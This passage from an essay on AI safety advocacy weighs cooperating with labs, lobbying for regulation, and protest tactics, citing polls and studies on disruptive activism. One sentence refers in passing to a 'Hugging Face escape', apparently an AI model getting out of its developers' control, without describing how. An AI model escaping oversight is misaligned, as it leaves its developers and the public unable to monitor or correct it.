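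Others prefer to work with the labs. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, helped develop the idea that a model's safeguards should depend on its measured abilities, and Anthropic consulted it before publishing the first such policy in September 2023. People who know how the models work can propose rules that engineers will follow, which protesters outside the office can't do. But outside testers need a lab's permission to see its models, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Google was able to give the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro after release and leave its other testers unnamed for months. Persuasion from inside has failed too, as it did when Turner tried to stop Google's Pentagon contract.

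Competition can also undermine private agreements. Axios reported in March 2026 that rivalry between labs and between countries was weakening safety commitments, because executives feared they would lose the lead if they held back.

The argument for concentrating on law is that it binds every lab at once, which solves the problem that defeated the pause letter. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for real regulation. His group therefore uses public pressure mainly to get laws passed. OpenAI has also asked for more law. In August 2026 it urged California to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and testing (Fortune, 2026). Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face escape. It would also impose on competitors some of the burdens that OpenAI had just taken on.

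Legislation is slow and depends on who is in power. Britain's government promised in 2024 to require leading labs to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 it had reportedly delayed its plans in order to align with the Trump administration. Governments can also use their power unpredictably. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes investors and executives who wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case official decisions about access to the strongest models.

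### Whether protest alienates people

Experiments on other movements suggest that disruptive tactics reduce public support. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property, mainly because they identified less with the protesters. In five of the experiments, they also supported the cause itself less.

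Disruption by one group can still help another. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that people were more favourable to a moderate group when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison.

Most AI safety protests have been too mild to provoke the reaction seen in the first set of experiments. Legal marches inconvenience few people, and hunger strikers mainly harm themselves. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, is closer to the groups in the experiments. This tactic may lose it support while making PauseAI look moderate. But both studies measured the opinions of people reading short descriptions, and neither tested whether a company or legislature gave in to protesters.

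When the polling group Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults in April 2023, about half supported a pause and about a quarter opposed one. Public opinion was not the main obstacle to the 2023 letter, but the labs could continue training without the public's agreement.
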